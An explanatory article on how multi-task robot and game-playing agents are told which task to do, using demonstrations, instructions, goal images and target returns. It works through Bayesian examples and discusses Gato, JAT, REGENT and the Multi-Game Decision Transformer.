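# How Multi-Task AI Agents Are Told What to Do: Demonstrations, Instructions, Goals and Rewards

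## How one agent is told which of many tasks to do

A multi-task agent is a single trained model that can carry out many tasks, such as playing dozens of video games or moving household objects with a robot arm. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) recounts that for most of the history of robot learning, engineers trained a separate model for each robot, task and environment. Choosing a task therefore meant choosing a model. When one model is shared across tasks, its input has to identify the task, and the part of the input that does this is the task signal.

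A user can tell an agent which task to do by giving it a recorded example of the task, a sentence describing it, a picture of the finished result or a target score. These signals differ in how much data they require, how precisely they specify what the user wants, and how well they work for tasks the agent wasn't trained on.

### The policy and how it learns

A policy is the trained function that maps what an agent observes to its next action. For a single task the usual notation is π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The observation might be a game screen, or a camera image together with the angles of a robot's joints. The action might be a button press or a small movement of the gripper. A multi-task policy has one more input, the task signal c:

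π(a | o, c)

Researchers call this conditioning the policy on c. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from task to task, and only c changes. Kadam and Parsa include the instruction in o, and their policy outputs a "chunk" of several future actions at once, but the idea is the same.

Engineers usually train such a policy by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recordings of an expert. The expert may be a person steering the robot by remote control, or another program that already does the task well. Every moment of a recording supplies one training example: what the expert observed, which task it was, and what the expert did. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In the notation used here it is

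L(θ) = −E₍ₒ,꜀,ₐ₎∼D [ log π_θ(a | o, c) ]

where D is the set of recordings, θ stands for the weights and E for the average over D. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, that example adds nothing to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6. No reward appears anywhere in the formula. The policy improves only by matching the expert more closely.

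Behaviour cloning suffers from covariate shift, a well-known weakness that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) discusses. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. A slightly misaligned grasp can put the robot in a situation outside those recordings, where its next action is less reliable, and the errors build up. As Gao and colleagues point out, a low loss therefore does not guarantee success when the policy acts on its own. A failed trial is also weak evidence about the task signal, since a robot can go for the right block and still drop it.

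Most of these policies are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of tokens. Each token is a unit of input, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a joint angle or a button press. The transformer outputs more tokens, which software converts into actions. It can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. A short instruction fits easily, but a recorded example with a camera image at every step can be too long to fit.

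Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers build a VLA by further training a vision-language model, already trained on web images and text, to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. The approach is attractive because the web data includes many words and objects that never appear in robot recordings.

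### When the observation is enough and when it is not

Suppose a robot arm is above a table with a red, a blue and a green block. The user may want red on blue, green on red, a tower of all three, or all the blocks pushed to one side. The camera image at the start is the same in every case. Just putting one block on another allows six possible tasks, because any of the three blocks can go on either of the other two. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, tested their agent Gato on a scene like this, where the goal was red on blue and the green block was a distraction.

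Without a signal that indicates the task, behaviour cloning can't learn which block to pick up. If half the recordings show the red block being placed on the blue one and half show the green block being placed there, the loss is lowest when the policy splits its probability evenly between reaching for red and reaching for green. A policy that can output only one movement does worse, because it learns the average of the two and lowers the gripper somewhere between the blocks. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem within a single task, where some experts grasp a cup by the handle and others by the rim.

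In Atari games, by contrast, the agent can tell its task from the screen, because a frame of Pong looks different from a frame of Breakout. If the recordings include both good and bad games, however, the agent can't tell from the screen how well it should play.

*Bi-VLA* (2025) uses two tasks in which a robot moves a ball to a target. In the first, the ball starts in a fixed place and has to go to one of two targets. The starting image is identical for both targets, so the robot needs a language command to know which one the user means. In the second, the ball starts in one of two places and the target is fixed, so the image is enough to determine what to do. Whether a policy needs a signal specifying the task therefore depends on the whole set of tasks it might be given.

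### The kinds of task signal

The simplest way to tell an agent which task to do is to give it the task's number. Engineers usually encode this as a one-hot vector, a list with one position per task that holds a 1 for the wanted task and a 0 everywhere else. The vector identifies the task exactly and takes almost no effort to provide, but it doesn't work for new tasks. A policy trained on a hundred tasks has no position 101, and if an engineer adds one, the weights attached to it are untrained. The policy also can't use the vectors to find a similar task it has already learned, because any two are equally far apart: "red on blue" is as far from "red on green" as it is from "open the drawer". Yu and Mooney (2022) conclude in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* that these vectors are adequate for the training tasks but very poor for any others.

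A demonstration is a recorded example of the task, usually including the observations and actions. The user can place it in the context window before the agent's own observations, where it is called a demonstration prompt. Gato receives its tasks this way. Other systems first compress the demonstration, or a video of it, into a single vector.

An instruction is a sentence such as "put the red block on the blue block". A pretrained language model typically turns the sentence into vectors. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the vectors for a new instruction can be close to those for instructions used to train the policy.

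A goal image shows the state the agent should bring about. Engineers can easily make training examples by labelling any recorded stretch of behaviour with its own last frame as the goal, a method called hindsight relabelling.

A target return is also a number, but it stands for a level of success. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. The policy trains on recordings of mixed quality, each labelled with its return, and the user then asks for a high return.

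### Reading a signal as inference

Apart from the task number, these signals seldom identify a task with certainty. They are better thought of as evidence about what the user wants, and Bayes' rule describes how evidence ought to shift belief:

P(task | signal) ∝ P(signal | task) × P(task)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the task before the signal arrived. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that a user with this task in mind would have produced this signal. Tenenbaum and Xu (2000) applied the rule to people learning a new word from a few examples in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, and it works the same way for a robot inferring a task from a demonstration.

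In the block table example, the red block is on the left, the blue in the middle and the green on the right. A person puts the red block on the blue one. Suppose the task must be "red on blue", "left block on middle block" or "any block on any other", and that all three were equally likely before the demonstration. Under either of the first two tasks, the person was certain to make this move. Under the third, the person had six ordered pairs of blocks to choose from, so the probability of this move was 1/6. The three likelihoods, 1, 1 and 1/6, add up to 13/6. Dividing each by that total gives the tasks' probabilities after the demonstration, which are 6/13, 6/13 and 1/13.

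Now someone shuffles the blocks, so that green is on the left, red in the middle and blue on the right. After one demonstration, an ideal learner that chose according to those probabilities would put red on blue 37 times in 78, green on red just as often, and stack one of the other four pairs the remaining 4 times.

A second demonstration, on the shuffled table, resolves the ambiguity. The person again puts the red block on the blue one. If the task were "left block on middle block", the person would have put green on red, so that task's probability falls to zero.

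| Possible task | Likelihood of first demonstration | Probability after it | Likelihood of second demonstration | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red on blue | 1 | 6/13 | 1 | 36/37 |
| Left block on middle block | 1 | 6/13 | 0 | 0 |
| Any block on any other | 1/6 | 1/13 | 1/6 | 1/37 |

If the person had repeated the demonstration without shuffling the blocks, "red on blue" and "left block on middle block" would have stayed level at 36/73 each, and further repeats would not have separated them. Varied demonstrations resolve this kind of ambiguity, but *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on inferring a user's goals, notes that they are expensive to collect.

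No demonstration contradicts "any block on any other", but its likelihood falls by a factor of six each time, because someone with such a loose task in mind would probably have stacked some other pair by now. Tenenbaum and Xu call this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit, each example makes the narrower ones more likely. People seem to reason this way. When experimenters labelled one dalmatian with a made-up word, participants often applied it to other dogs as well, but after seeing three labelled dalmatians they applied it only to dalmatians. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build a similar preference into a robot system. Their hypotheses are logical formulas about what must always hold, what must happen eventually and in which order, and each extra condition that a demonstration satisfies doubles the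 likelihood.

Three hypotheses are far too few, because the person might have meant "red on blue without touching green" or "red on blue, approaching from the left", and both demonstrations may fit those equally well. The priors also matter, since if colour tasks had been nine times as common as position tasks, the first demonstration would have left colour ahead by nine to one.

A trained transformer contains no such list, but one that trained well enough would behave as if it had applied Bayes' rule, with priors that come from its training data. This is because the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often the experts took each action, given that observation and that signal. Those frequencies are an average over all the tasks that fit the signal, weighted by how common each was in the recordings. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue along these lines for language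 models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the context window, with no change to the weights, and on their account the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) cautions that the hidden variable is only implicit, and that engineers neither know what it is nor control the prior over it. The fractions above are best taken as the standard a perfect learner would meet, and real policies can fall well short of it.

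### A sentence and a goal image on the same table

The sentence "put the red block on the blue block" conveys what took two demonstrations to show, since hardly anyone who meant "left block on middle block" would phrase it that way. But it doesn't specify whether the arm may move the blue block first, how exactly the edges should line up, or what should happen to the green block. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes tidying and rearranging objects as a standard challenge for robots, observes that several end states usually satisfy the same description. A user can add detail, but *RT-Sketch* (2024), a paper on instructing robots with drawings, points out that precise placement can take a lengthy description. Yu and Mooney note that people also describe the same task in very different words and skip steps that seem obvious to them. And the sentence is useful only if training has linked "red"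 and "on" to the right pixels and movements.

Unlike the sentence, a photograph of the finished stack fixes the position and alignment of every visible block. It also fixes details the user may not care about. If the green block is visible, the photograph doesn't show whether its position is part of the task or an accident. If the stack hides the green block, the photograph doesn't specify its position at all. *MUTEX* (2023), which trains one policy on several kinds of signal, warns that policies can come to depend on irrelevant details, such as objects in the background.

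The photograph also shows only one end state on one table. "Red on blue" and "left block on middle block" lead to the same picture here, so the robot does not have to decide between them, but the picture does not show which to follow when the blocks are arranged differently, or what route to take. According to *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a goal image is sufficient when only the visible endpoint matters, while a demonstration also conveys a path or an order. Its example is a drawing, where the finished picture does not reveal the order of the strokes. Language can express constraints, preferences and corrections that are hard to photograph, such as "and don't knock over the green one", as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bridging Language and Action*.

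A person can combine signals. If they give the first demonstration and add "watch the colours", the position hypothesis becomes much less likely without any shuffling. Yu and Mooney designed their policy around this idea, giving it a demonstration and a sentence together.

### Data cost, ambiguity and generalisation

Each kind of task signal requires data for training and work from the user for each new task. Training requires recordings and any labels that turn them into examples of the task signal. Someone has to write an instruction for a recording, whereas its last frame can serve as a goal image with no extra work. Yu and Mooney call the user's work on each new task after training teacher effort. It may be one sentence, one photograph or several demonstrations. If none of these works, the agent may need fine-tuning, meaning further training on recordings of the new task. A signal that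 takes less work to prepare for training can take more work for each new task. For example, a one-hot number adds almost no work to training, but every new task then requires fine-tuning. Comparisons of training data are rough because researchers count data in different units. Of the 43 robot manipulation papers that Kadam and Parsa examined, only 16 give a single count of robot episodes.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the agent receives the signal. It can be calculated in the block example, where even the best guess after one demonstration has a 7 in 13 chance of being wrong. Real tasks come with no list of hypotheses, so researchers have to look for ambiguity in the agent's behaviour. The typical symptom is that the agent does the wrong task competently, such as neatly stacking green on red. However, this can also happen when the signal was clear but the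 policy did not use it.

Generalisation is how well the policy works outside its training conditions. Researchers test it with held-out tasks, which they keep out of the training data. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes from the training conditions by what they affect. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once.

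Four kinds of generalisation matter when comparing task signals. A new scene keeps the task but changes the surroundings, such as the tablecloth, the lighting or the positions of the blocks. New wording keeps the behaviour but changes the sentence, as when "put the red block on the blue block" becomes "set the red cube on top of the blue one". A new combination joins familiar parts that never occurred together in training, such as green on red after training on green on blue and blue on red. A new skill requires a movement that no recording contains, such as twisting a block when the experts only lifted and placed them. Researchers may call any of the last three an unseen task, although new wording requires no new movement, while a new skill requires one that the policy had no chance to copy during behaviour cloning.

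## Gato: an expert demonstration placed before the task

DeepMind published Gato, a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights, in May 2022. It uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks and prompted it with a demonstration when the observation didn't make clear which task to do. Gato is small and its scores are modest by 2026 standards, but its paper gives enough detail to work out how much of a demonstration the model could use.

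### How a demonstration becomes a prompt

Gato represents all its data as one flat sequence of tokens. Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, and an image becomes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A button press is already a whole number, but a joint angle is continuous, so the software maps it into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of 1,024 levels. Each timestep consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens, and an episode consists of its timesteps in order.

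Training works as it does for a language model, except that only some of the tokens count towards the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here s_l is the token at position l of sequence b. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if that token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore never learns to predict camera images or joint angles, which are only inputs. For control tasks, this is behaviour cloning in which everything earlier in the sequence takes the place of both the observation o and the task signal c.

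Such a sequence may not identify its task. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, observations and actions have the same format whether the arm should open a drawer or close it. Reed and colleagues put a prompt in front of 25% of the training sequences instead of using one-hot task numbers. Each prompt came from an episode in which the same source agent did the same task. The source agent is the expert program that produced the recording, so the prompt can also show how that expert moves.

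In each batch of 512 sequences, 128 start with a prompt. Of these prompts, 64 come from the end of an episode and work much like a goal image, for example by showing a drawer already open. The other 64 are stretches sampled uniformly from an episode. The remaining 384 sequences have no prompt, so Gato also learns to act without one.

At test time, the user supplies a successful demonstration. By default, the software takes the first 1,024 tokens of it, then appends the environment's first observation. Gato samples an action one token at a time, the software carries out the action, and the environment returns the next observation. This repeats until the episode ends.

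### How much of the demonstration fits

Gato's context window is also 1,024 tokens, so the default prompt fills it. The training data for the real stacking robot comes to about 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes, or roughly 62,400 tokens per episode. Each episode has 400 timesteps, which gives 156 tokens per timestep. Two camera images, each 128 by 128 pixels, take up 128 of these, one per image patch. That leaves 28 tokens for the joint angles, the gripper, the separator and the action.

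The window therefore holds about six and a half timesteps. The robot runs at 20 timesteps a second, so the prompt covers about a third of a second from a 20-second demonstration. By default the prompt comes from the start of the recording, so the arm has probably not touched a block yet.

Each new timestep then adds 156 tokens and pushes the oldest 156 out of the window. After seven timesteps the whole prompt is gone, with 393 timesteps still to come. Reed and colleagues partly made up for this with Transformer-XL memory, which stores the network's internal results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can still attend to them. It helped at test time, although they had not used it in training. On the physical robot they cut the context length to 1, presumably one timestep, because the model was otherwise too slow to make 20 decisions a second. That left no room for a demonstration, but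 the robot did not need one because every stacking episode in its training data had the same goal, red on blue.

The same division for other domains shows that the average episode is too long for the window in every case. The table gives Gato's average scores, where 0% is the performance of a random policy and 100% is that of each task's expert.

| Domain | Tokens in an average episode | Windows needed | Gato's score |
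|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen (generated video games) | 2,800 | 3 | 60.8% |
| BabyAI (written missions in a grid world) | 4,900 | 5 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab (3D navigation) | 11,800 | 12 | 91.4% |
| Atari | 19,900 | 20 | 30.9% |
| Meta-World | 35,800 | 35 | 87.0% |
| Simulated block stacking | 63,000 | 62 | 58.0% |

### Results and the cost of the experts

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. On the real robot, with block shapes it had never handled, it did about as well as an earlier policy that could only stack blocks. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on one set of shapes and 66.5% on another, compared with 23% and 66% for the earlier policy.

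These scores provide little evidence of the prompt's effect, because Reed and colleagues used a prompt by default in all their control results. They mention only that different prompt structures performed very similarly in preliminary experiments. Many of the tasks, such as the Atari games, also don't need a prompt, and BabyAI's observations already include the mission in words.

The prompts took almost no work to prepare for training, because they are pieces of recordings already in the training set, but making those recordings took a lot of work. The control data holds 63 million episodes and 1.5 trillion tokens, and most of it comes from other agents that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Reed and colleagues trained an agent on each Atari game for 200 million steps, or about 10 billion steps for the 51 standard games. For a set of 38 simulated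 walking bodies, they trained a separate agent on each body 30 times, for a total of 1,140 training runs. BabyAI came with a scripted bot that had access to information hidden from the player. The real-robot episodes add up to about 87 hours of robot time, and the policy that controlled the arm came from an earlier project.

*A Generalist Agent*, the paper that introduced Gato, reports that it was effective to keep only training episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return. So before Gato could learn a control task, another program usually had to do it well. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, also from 2022, relaxes this requirement by learning from both good and bad play.

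### JAT: the same idea without a prompt

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, tested whether an agent like Gato needs the prompt at all. They object that the prompt requires someone to have a demonstration complete enough to define the task. Their open-source model, JAT, is about a sixth of Gato's size and, instead of a prompt, gets the latest reward as part of each observation. Reward is a weaker signal at the start, because it is always zero at the first timestep, but after that it can indicate whether the agent is on the right track.

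JAT also uses fewer tokens per timestep than Gato. It compresses each observation into one token, however large the image, and each action into another, so its 512-token window holds 256 timesteps. That is 19 times as many as Gato's window holds for Atari and more than 25 times as many for Meta-World.

To measure the effect of ambiguity, Gallouédec and colleagues picked ten Meta-World tasks at random and trained three kinds of model on them: a separate agent for each task, one shared agent without rewards, and one shared agent with rewards. The shared agent without rewards had only the scene to indicate the task, yet it reached 97.6% of expert performance. Adding rewards barely helped, since a run with them beat a run without them 51.8% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so the true figure could be 50%. Apparently the starting positions and objects were usually enough to identify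 the task.

But the 97.6% is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. If the agent had confused a few tasks, their scores could be among those left out. The plain average, which includes every run, showed the largest gap between the models. When JAT trained on all 50 Meta-World tasks, it never learned some of them, such as basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect ambiguity but did not confirm it.

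JAT averaged 62.8% on Meta-World and Gato 87.0%, while both averaged about 31% on Atari. The prompt may have helped Gato on Meta-World, where tasks look alike, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two projects used different experts to set the 100% mark and Gato's Meta-World observations included the internal state of the physics simulator.

### Self-delusion: the agent's own actions as evidence

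When a task is ambiguous at the start, a wrong guess by the agent can lead to more wrong actions, because the agent treats its earlier actions as evidence of what the task is. Its context window contains those actions in the same format as the expert's. In the training recordings, the earlier actions came from an expert who knew the task, so they were good evidence. At test time they come from the agent, which may be guessing. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

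The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of this expert, but not told where the prize is, picks each box with probability 1/2. Say it picks box 1. In every recording where the expert opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 1/2.

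Over many steps the error can reinforce itself, as it does in their example of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/5 for each arm being the best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. There are two ways to update on this:

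- If the pull counts as evidence, as it would if the expert had made it, arm 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each other arm gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is the best *rises* from 1/5 to 1/3.
- If only the result counts, the weights are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each of the others. The probability falls to 1/13.

With the faulty update, every further loss on arm 3 doubles that arm's odds relative to every other arm. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With the faulty update, the agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those two it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. With the correct update, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs.

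The correct update treats the agent's action as an intervention, written do(a) in the mathematics of cause and effect. If θ is the unknown task, a the action and o what the agent observes afterwards, then

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

The usual factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert on task θ would choose this action, no longer appears, so the agent learns about the task only from the effects of its actions.

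To train a model that behaves this way, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action and carries it out. The expert, who knows the task, reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action. The episode continues from the model's own action. The model's history during training therefore includes actions it chose without knowing the task, and it learns not to treat them as evidence of what the task is.

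This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Recordings aren't enough, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that contains the model's action may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues point out that more data doesn't solve this, and they leave open the problem of learning only from recordings.

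Reed and colleagues relied on the prompt rather than counterfactual teaching. In principle, the prompt settles the task before the agent acts. But a prompt that leaves the context window after a few timesteps can't keep the task settled unless the stored memory preserves what it showed. If Gato's stacking data had mixed red on blue with green on blue, an early drift of the arm towards the green block could then have become evidence that green was the right one.

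The problem is small when the observations identify the task, which is consistent with JAT's high score without rewards. Ortega and colleagues also warn that asking a model for a particular goal or return can cause the same error, because the model may treat the request as evidence about its situation.

### New tasks by fine-tuning

The results so far are all for tasks in the training data. Reed and colleagues held out four tasks to test Gato on new ones: swinging up a pole on a cart, a Meta-World assembly task, collecting apples in the right order in DM Lab, and Atari Boxing. Ideally, they write, Gato would have learned each task from demonstrations in the prompt, but too little of a demonstration fitted in the context window, and in early tests on new environments prompting gave no significant improvement over no prompt. They instead fine-tuned the model on between 1 and 1,000 episodes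 of each task.

Reed and colleagues ran these tests on a smaller version of Gato with 364 million weights. Training on all the other data first gave the best results on the pole and assembly tasks. On the apple task, training on DM Lab alone first was enough to approach the maximum score. In Boxing, earlier training didn't help, and a network trained from scratch seemed to do better. They suggest this is because the game looks too different from everything else in the data.

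After fine-tuning on ten episodes of the robot stacking red objects on blue ones, in unfamiliar shapes, the full-size Gato matched the expert that had produced the demonstrations. With 100 or 1,000 episodes, it outperformed the expert.

Reed and colleagues then changed the task to stacking the blue block on the green one. All of Gato's stacking data, simulated and real, had shown the red block going onto the blue one. An operator recorded 500 demonstrations of the new task in 2 hours and 45 minutes, steering the real arm with a 3D mouse. They fine-tuned Gato on these and found that it helped to mix in simulated demonstrations of the same task, at about 10% of the training samples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of its attempts on the real robot. A policy trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

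The policy trained from scratch had apparently learned which task to do. It consistently moved towards the blue block, and occasionally picked it up and put it on the green one, but it almost never built a stable stack. Gato's earlier training had mainly given it the skill of stacking. The new demonstrations also taught Gato about these particular blocks, which were not in its original data. Before fine-tuning, it had stacked the red block on the blue one in only 24.5% of attempts with what appears to be the same set of shapes.

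This is a laborious way to tell an agent what to do. Changing two colours in the goal took 500 recorded demonstrations and another round of training. The demonstrations also no longer worked as a task signal, because their effect was now in the weights.

### REGENT: choosing which moments to show

A longer window is one answer to Gato's problem, but *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) keeps the window short and changes what goes into it. At every timestep, the agent searches the user's demonstrations for the 19 moments most similar to the present one. It places those observations, with their rewards and the expert's actions, before the current observation. The context is therefore always relevant to the current situation and never scrolls out of the window.

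They first tried something even simpler, an agent with no neural network policy that finds the single most similar moment and repeats the expert's action. REGENT combines this copying agent with a transformer:

π(a) = e^(−10d) × π_copy(a) + (1 − e^(−10d)) × π_transformer(a)

Here d is the distance to the nearest recorded moment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0, the agent only copies. Copying has a weight of 37% at a distance of 0.1 and less than 1% at 0.5.

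Sridhar and colleagues compared the methods on five Meta-World tasks and three Atari games that none of the models had trained on. Gato's weights are not public, so they instead used a JAT model retrained on the same data as REGENT. A score of 0 again means random play, and 1 means the expert's level.

| Method | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| JAT | 0.019 |
| JAT, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 0.029 |
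| JAT, given retrieved moments | 0.165 |
| Copying the nearest moment | 0.473 |
| REGENT | 0.602 |
| REGENT, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 0.633 |

The poor result for fine-tuned JAT doesn't contradict Gato's success at stacking blue on green. Sridhar and colleagues made only three passes over the demonstrations, at a low learning rate, while Gato was trained for 10,000 steps on a new task close to one it had already been trained on. A different fine-tuning method, applied to a JAT trained with five to ten times as much data, reached 0.143.

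Copying accounts for much of REGENT's success. Without the copying term, REGENT did no better than random play on new tasks, so its transformer had not learned to work out a new task from context on its own. REGENT also needs more than one example. Users gave it 25 to 100 demonstrations for each Meta-World task and 3 to 16 for each Atari game. Scores varied widely between games, from at most 0.09 on Alien to 0.86 on Ms. Pac-Man. On two simulated robots with unfamiliar bodies, REGENT scored 0.008, while plain copying scored 0.164.

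An earlier model, the multi-trajectory transformer, used a longer context window to take up to four complete demonstrations as its prompt. When both models had four demonstrations, REGENT scored higher on all four new Procgen games where the two could be compared, though only slightly on one. Attending to such long prompts was so computationally demanding that the earlier model's developers had to stop its games after 200 steps, which probably lowered its scores. In 2026, robot models such as GEN-1.5 returned to prompting with a single recorded example.

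Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, train a model that needs no demonstration from the user. It works across several domains and learns a task in context, by trial and error. They use algorithm distillation, in which the model imitates the recorded progress of a learning program from its poor first attempts onwards, and they report that this is competitive with copying experts. However, the environment has to supply a reward, and the agent has to be free to fail while it finds out what the task is.

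## Multi-Game Decision Transformer: asking for a high score

Reed and colleagues kept mainly expert-quality episodes for Gato's training. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) at Google instead trained on everything, including the play of programs that had barely started to learn. Their transformer has 200 million weights and plays 41 Atari games. It takes a target return as its task signal, which researchers call return conditioning.

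### Where the return goes in the sequence

Each timestep of a recording is encoded as tokens for the observation, return, action and reward, in that order. The observation is a greyscale image cut into 36 patches, with one token per patch. The other three take one token each, so a timestep uses 39 tokens. The model processes four timesteps at once, or 156 tokens. Lee and colleagues reduce every reward to −1, 0 or +1 and round the return to a whole number between −20 and 100.

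During training, the return token holds the score the recorded player went on to collect. This is hindsight relabelling with a number instead of a goal image. A recording of poor play is then a correct example of how to get a low score, so the model can learn from it without learning to play badly when asked for a high score.

The original Decision Transformer of 2021 put the return before the observation, so the user had to supply it. Multi-Game Decision Transformer puts the return after the observation, so the model can use the screen to predict a probability for each of the 121 possible returns.

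The recordings come from DQN, a reinforcement learning program, as it learned each game from scratch. Each game has two training runs, with 50 snapshots of the program per run and a million steps per snapshot. That makes 100 million steps per game and 4.1 billion across all the games. Lee and colleagues did not filter or rebalance the recordings.

### Expert action inference

A model that simply imitated these recordings would play like a mixture of beginner and expert. It needs to aim for a return that is high but possible from the current position in the game. A fixed request would not work across games. In Freeway, for example, the best of the multi-game models that Lee and colleagues compared scored 32, so a request for 100 would match nothing in the recordings.

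Their solution, expert action inference, starts from the model's own predictions and shifts them upwards:

log P(R | expert, …) = log P(R | …) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

The dots stand for everything in the context window, and the software rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula combines Bayes' rule with the assumption that the probability of play being expert grows exponentially with its return. Lee and colleagues set κ to 10, R_low to −20 and R_high to 100, so every 12 extra points of return add 1 to the logarithm, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

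Suppose that, on some screen, the model considers only four returns possible:

| Return | Model's probability | Multiplier | Product | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 7% |
| 28 | 0.3 | 54.6 | 16.4 | 26% |
| 52 | 0.0999 | 403.4 | 40.3 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 22,026 | 2.2 | 3% |

The most likely target return is now 52 instead of 4, and about one in ten recorded players reached 52 from this point in the game. A return of 100 stays unlikely despite its huge multiplier, because the players almost never reached it. If the software draws 52, the model outputs action probabilities given that return, perhaps 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and the software draws an action from them. The game then gives a reward and a new screen, and the procedure repeats, so the target can rise or fall during play.

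With κ at 0, the two draws would amount to behaviour cloning, because the model would draw each return as often as the recorded players achieved it. A simpler variant, which draws 128 returns and keeps the highest, worked about as well.

### Results on old and new games

The model reached an interquartile mean of 126% of human level across the 41 games, on a scale where 0% is random play. The recordings averaged 101% by the same measure. Models trained on a single game still did better. Training took eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and Lee and colleagues trained the full-size model only once. Five runs of a version with 40 million weights averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

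To isolate the effect of the return, the paper compares the model with the same transformer trained without return tokens, which makes it a behaviour cloning model. The paper reports that return conditioning won in 31 of the 41 games. It scored 5,174 in Seaquest, against 1,176 for behaviour cloning, and 291 against 186 in Breakout. It lost in Bank Heist, 5 to 63.

The researchers also tested whether bad play was worth keeping in the training data. They trained the 40-million-weight models on only the top 10% of episodes by return from each game. Behaviour cloning did better with this expert play alone, as Gato's designers would have expected. The return-conditioned model did better when trained on all the data, and it then also beat behaviour cloning trained only on expert play. The model can learn from bad play what happens after mistakes, and the return label stops it from copying them.

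Lee and colleagues did not establish whether the model could play an unfamiliar game without fine-tuning. They held out five games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each on 1% of that game's recordings, or between 500,000 and a million steps. The return-conditioned model did best of the five pretrained models they compared this way, and all five beat a model trained from scratch on the same 1%.

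### How well to play, but not what to do

A target return specifies how well the agent should act. This model can identify the game from the screen alone because no two of the games look alike.

On the block table, asking for a high return would not be enough to identify the task. If putting red on blue and putting green on blue both earn a reward of 1, asking for a return of 1 rules out the failures but fits both tasks. Asking for more would not help, since no recording has a higher return.

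The two tasks can be told apart if each has its own reward. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes return conditioning with a list of targets, one for each kind of reward. The user could then ask for (1, 0) to get red on blue and (0, 1) to get green on blue. Such a list is little more than a one-hot task number, and each new task needs its own reward function and newly labelled recordings.

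### Luck and skill

The main objection to return conditioning is that a high return in a recording may have been due to luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) raised it in *You Can't Count on Luck*, and Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) raised it independently in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, both within weeks of the Google paper.

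Consider a game with one move. Option A gives 10 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, while option B always gives 5. The recordings contain 500 plays of each option, and about 50 of the plays of A scored 10. A user who wants the best result asks for a return of 10. Every recording with that return is a play of A, so the policy always chooses A, and its average return is 1. If the user had asked for 5, the policy would have chosen B and received 5 every time.

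Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If β(a | s) is how often the recorded players chose action a in situation s, a perfectly trained policy follows

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

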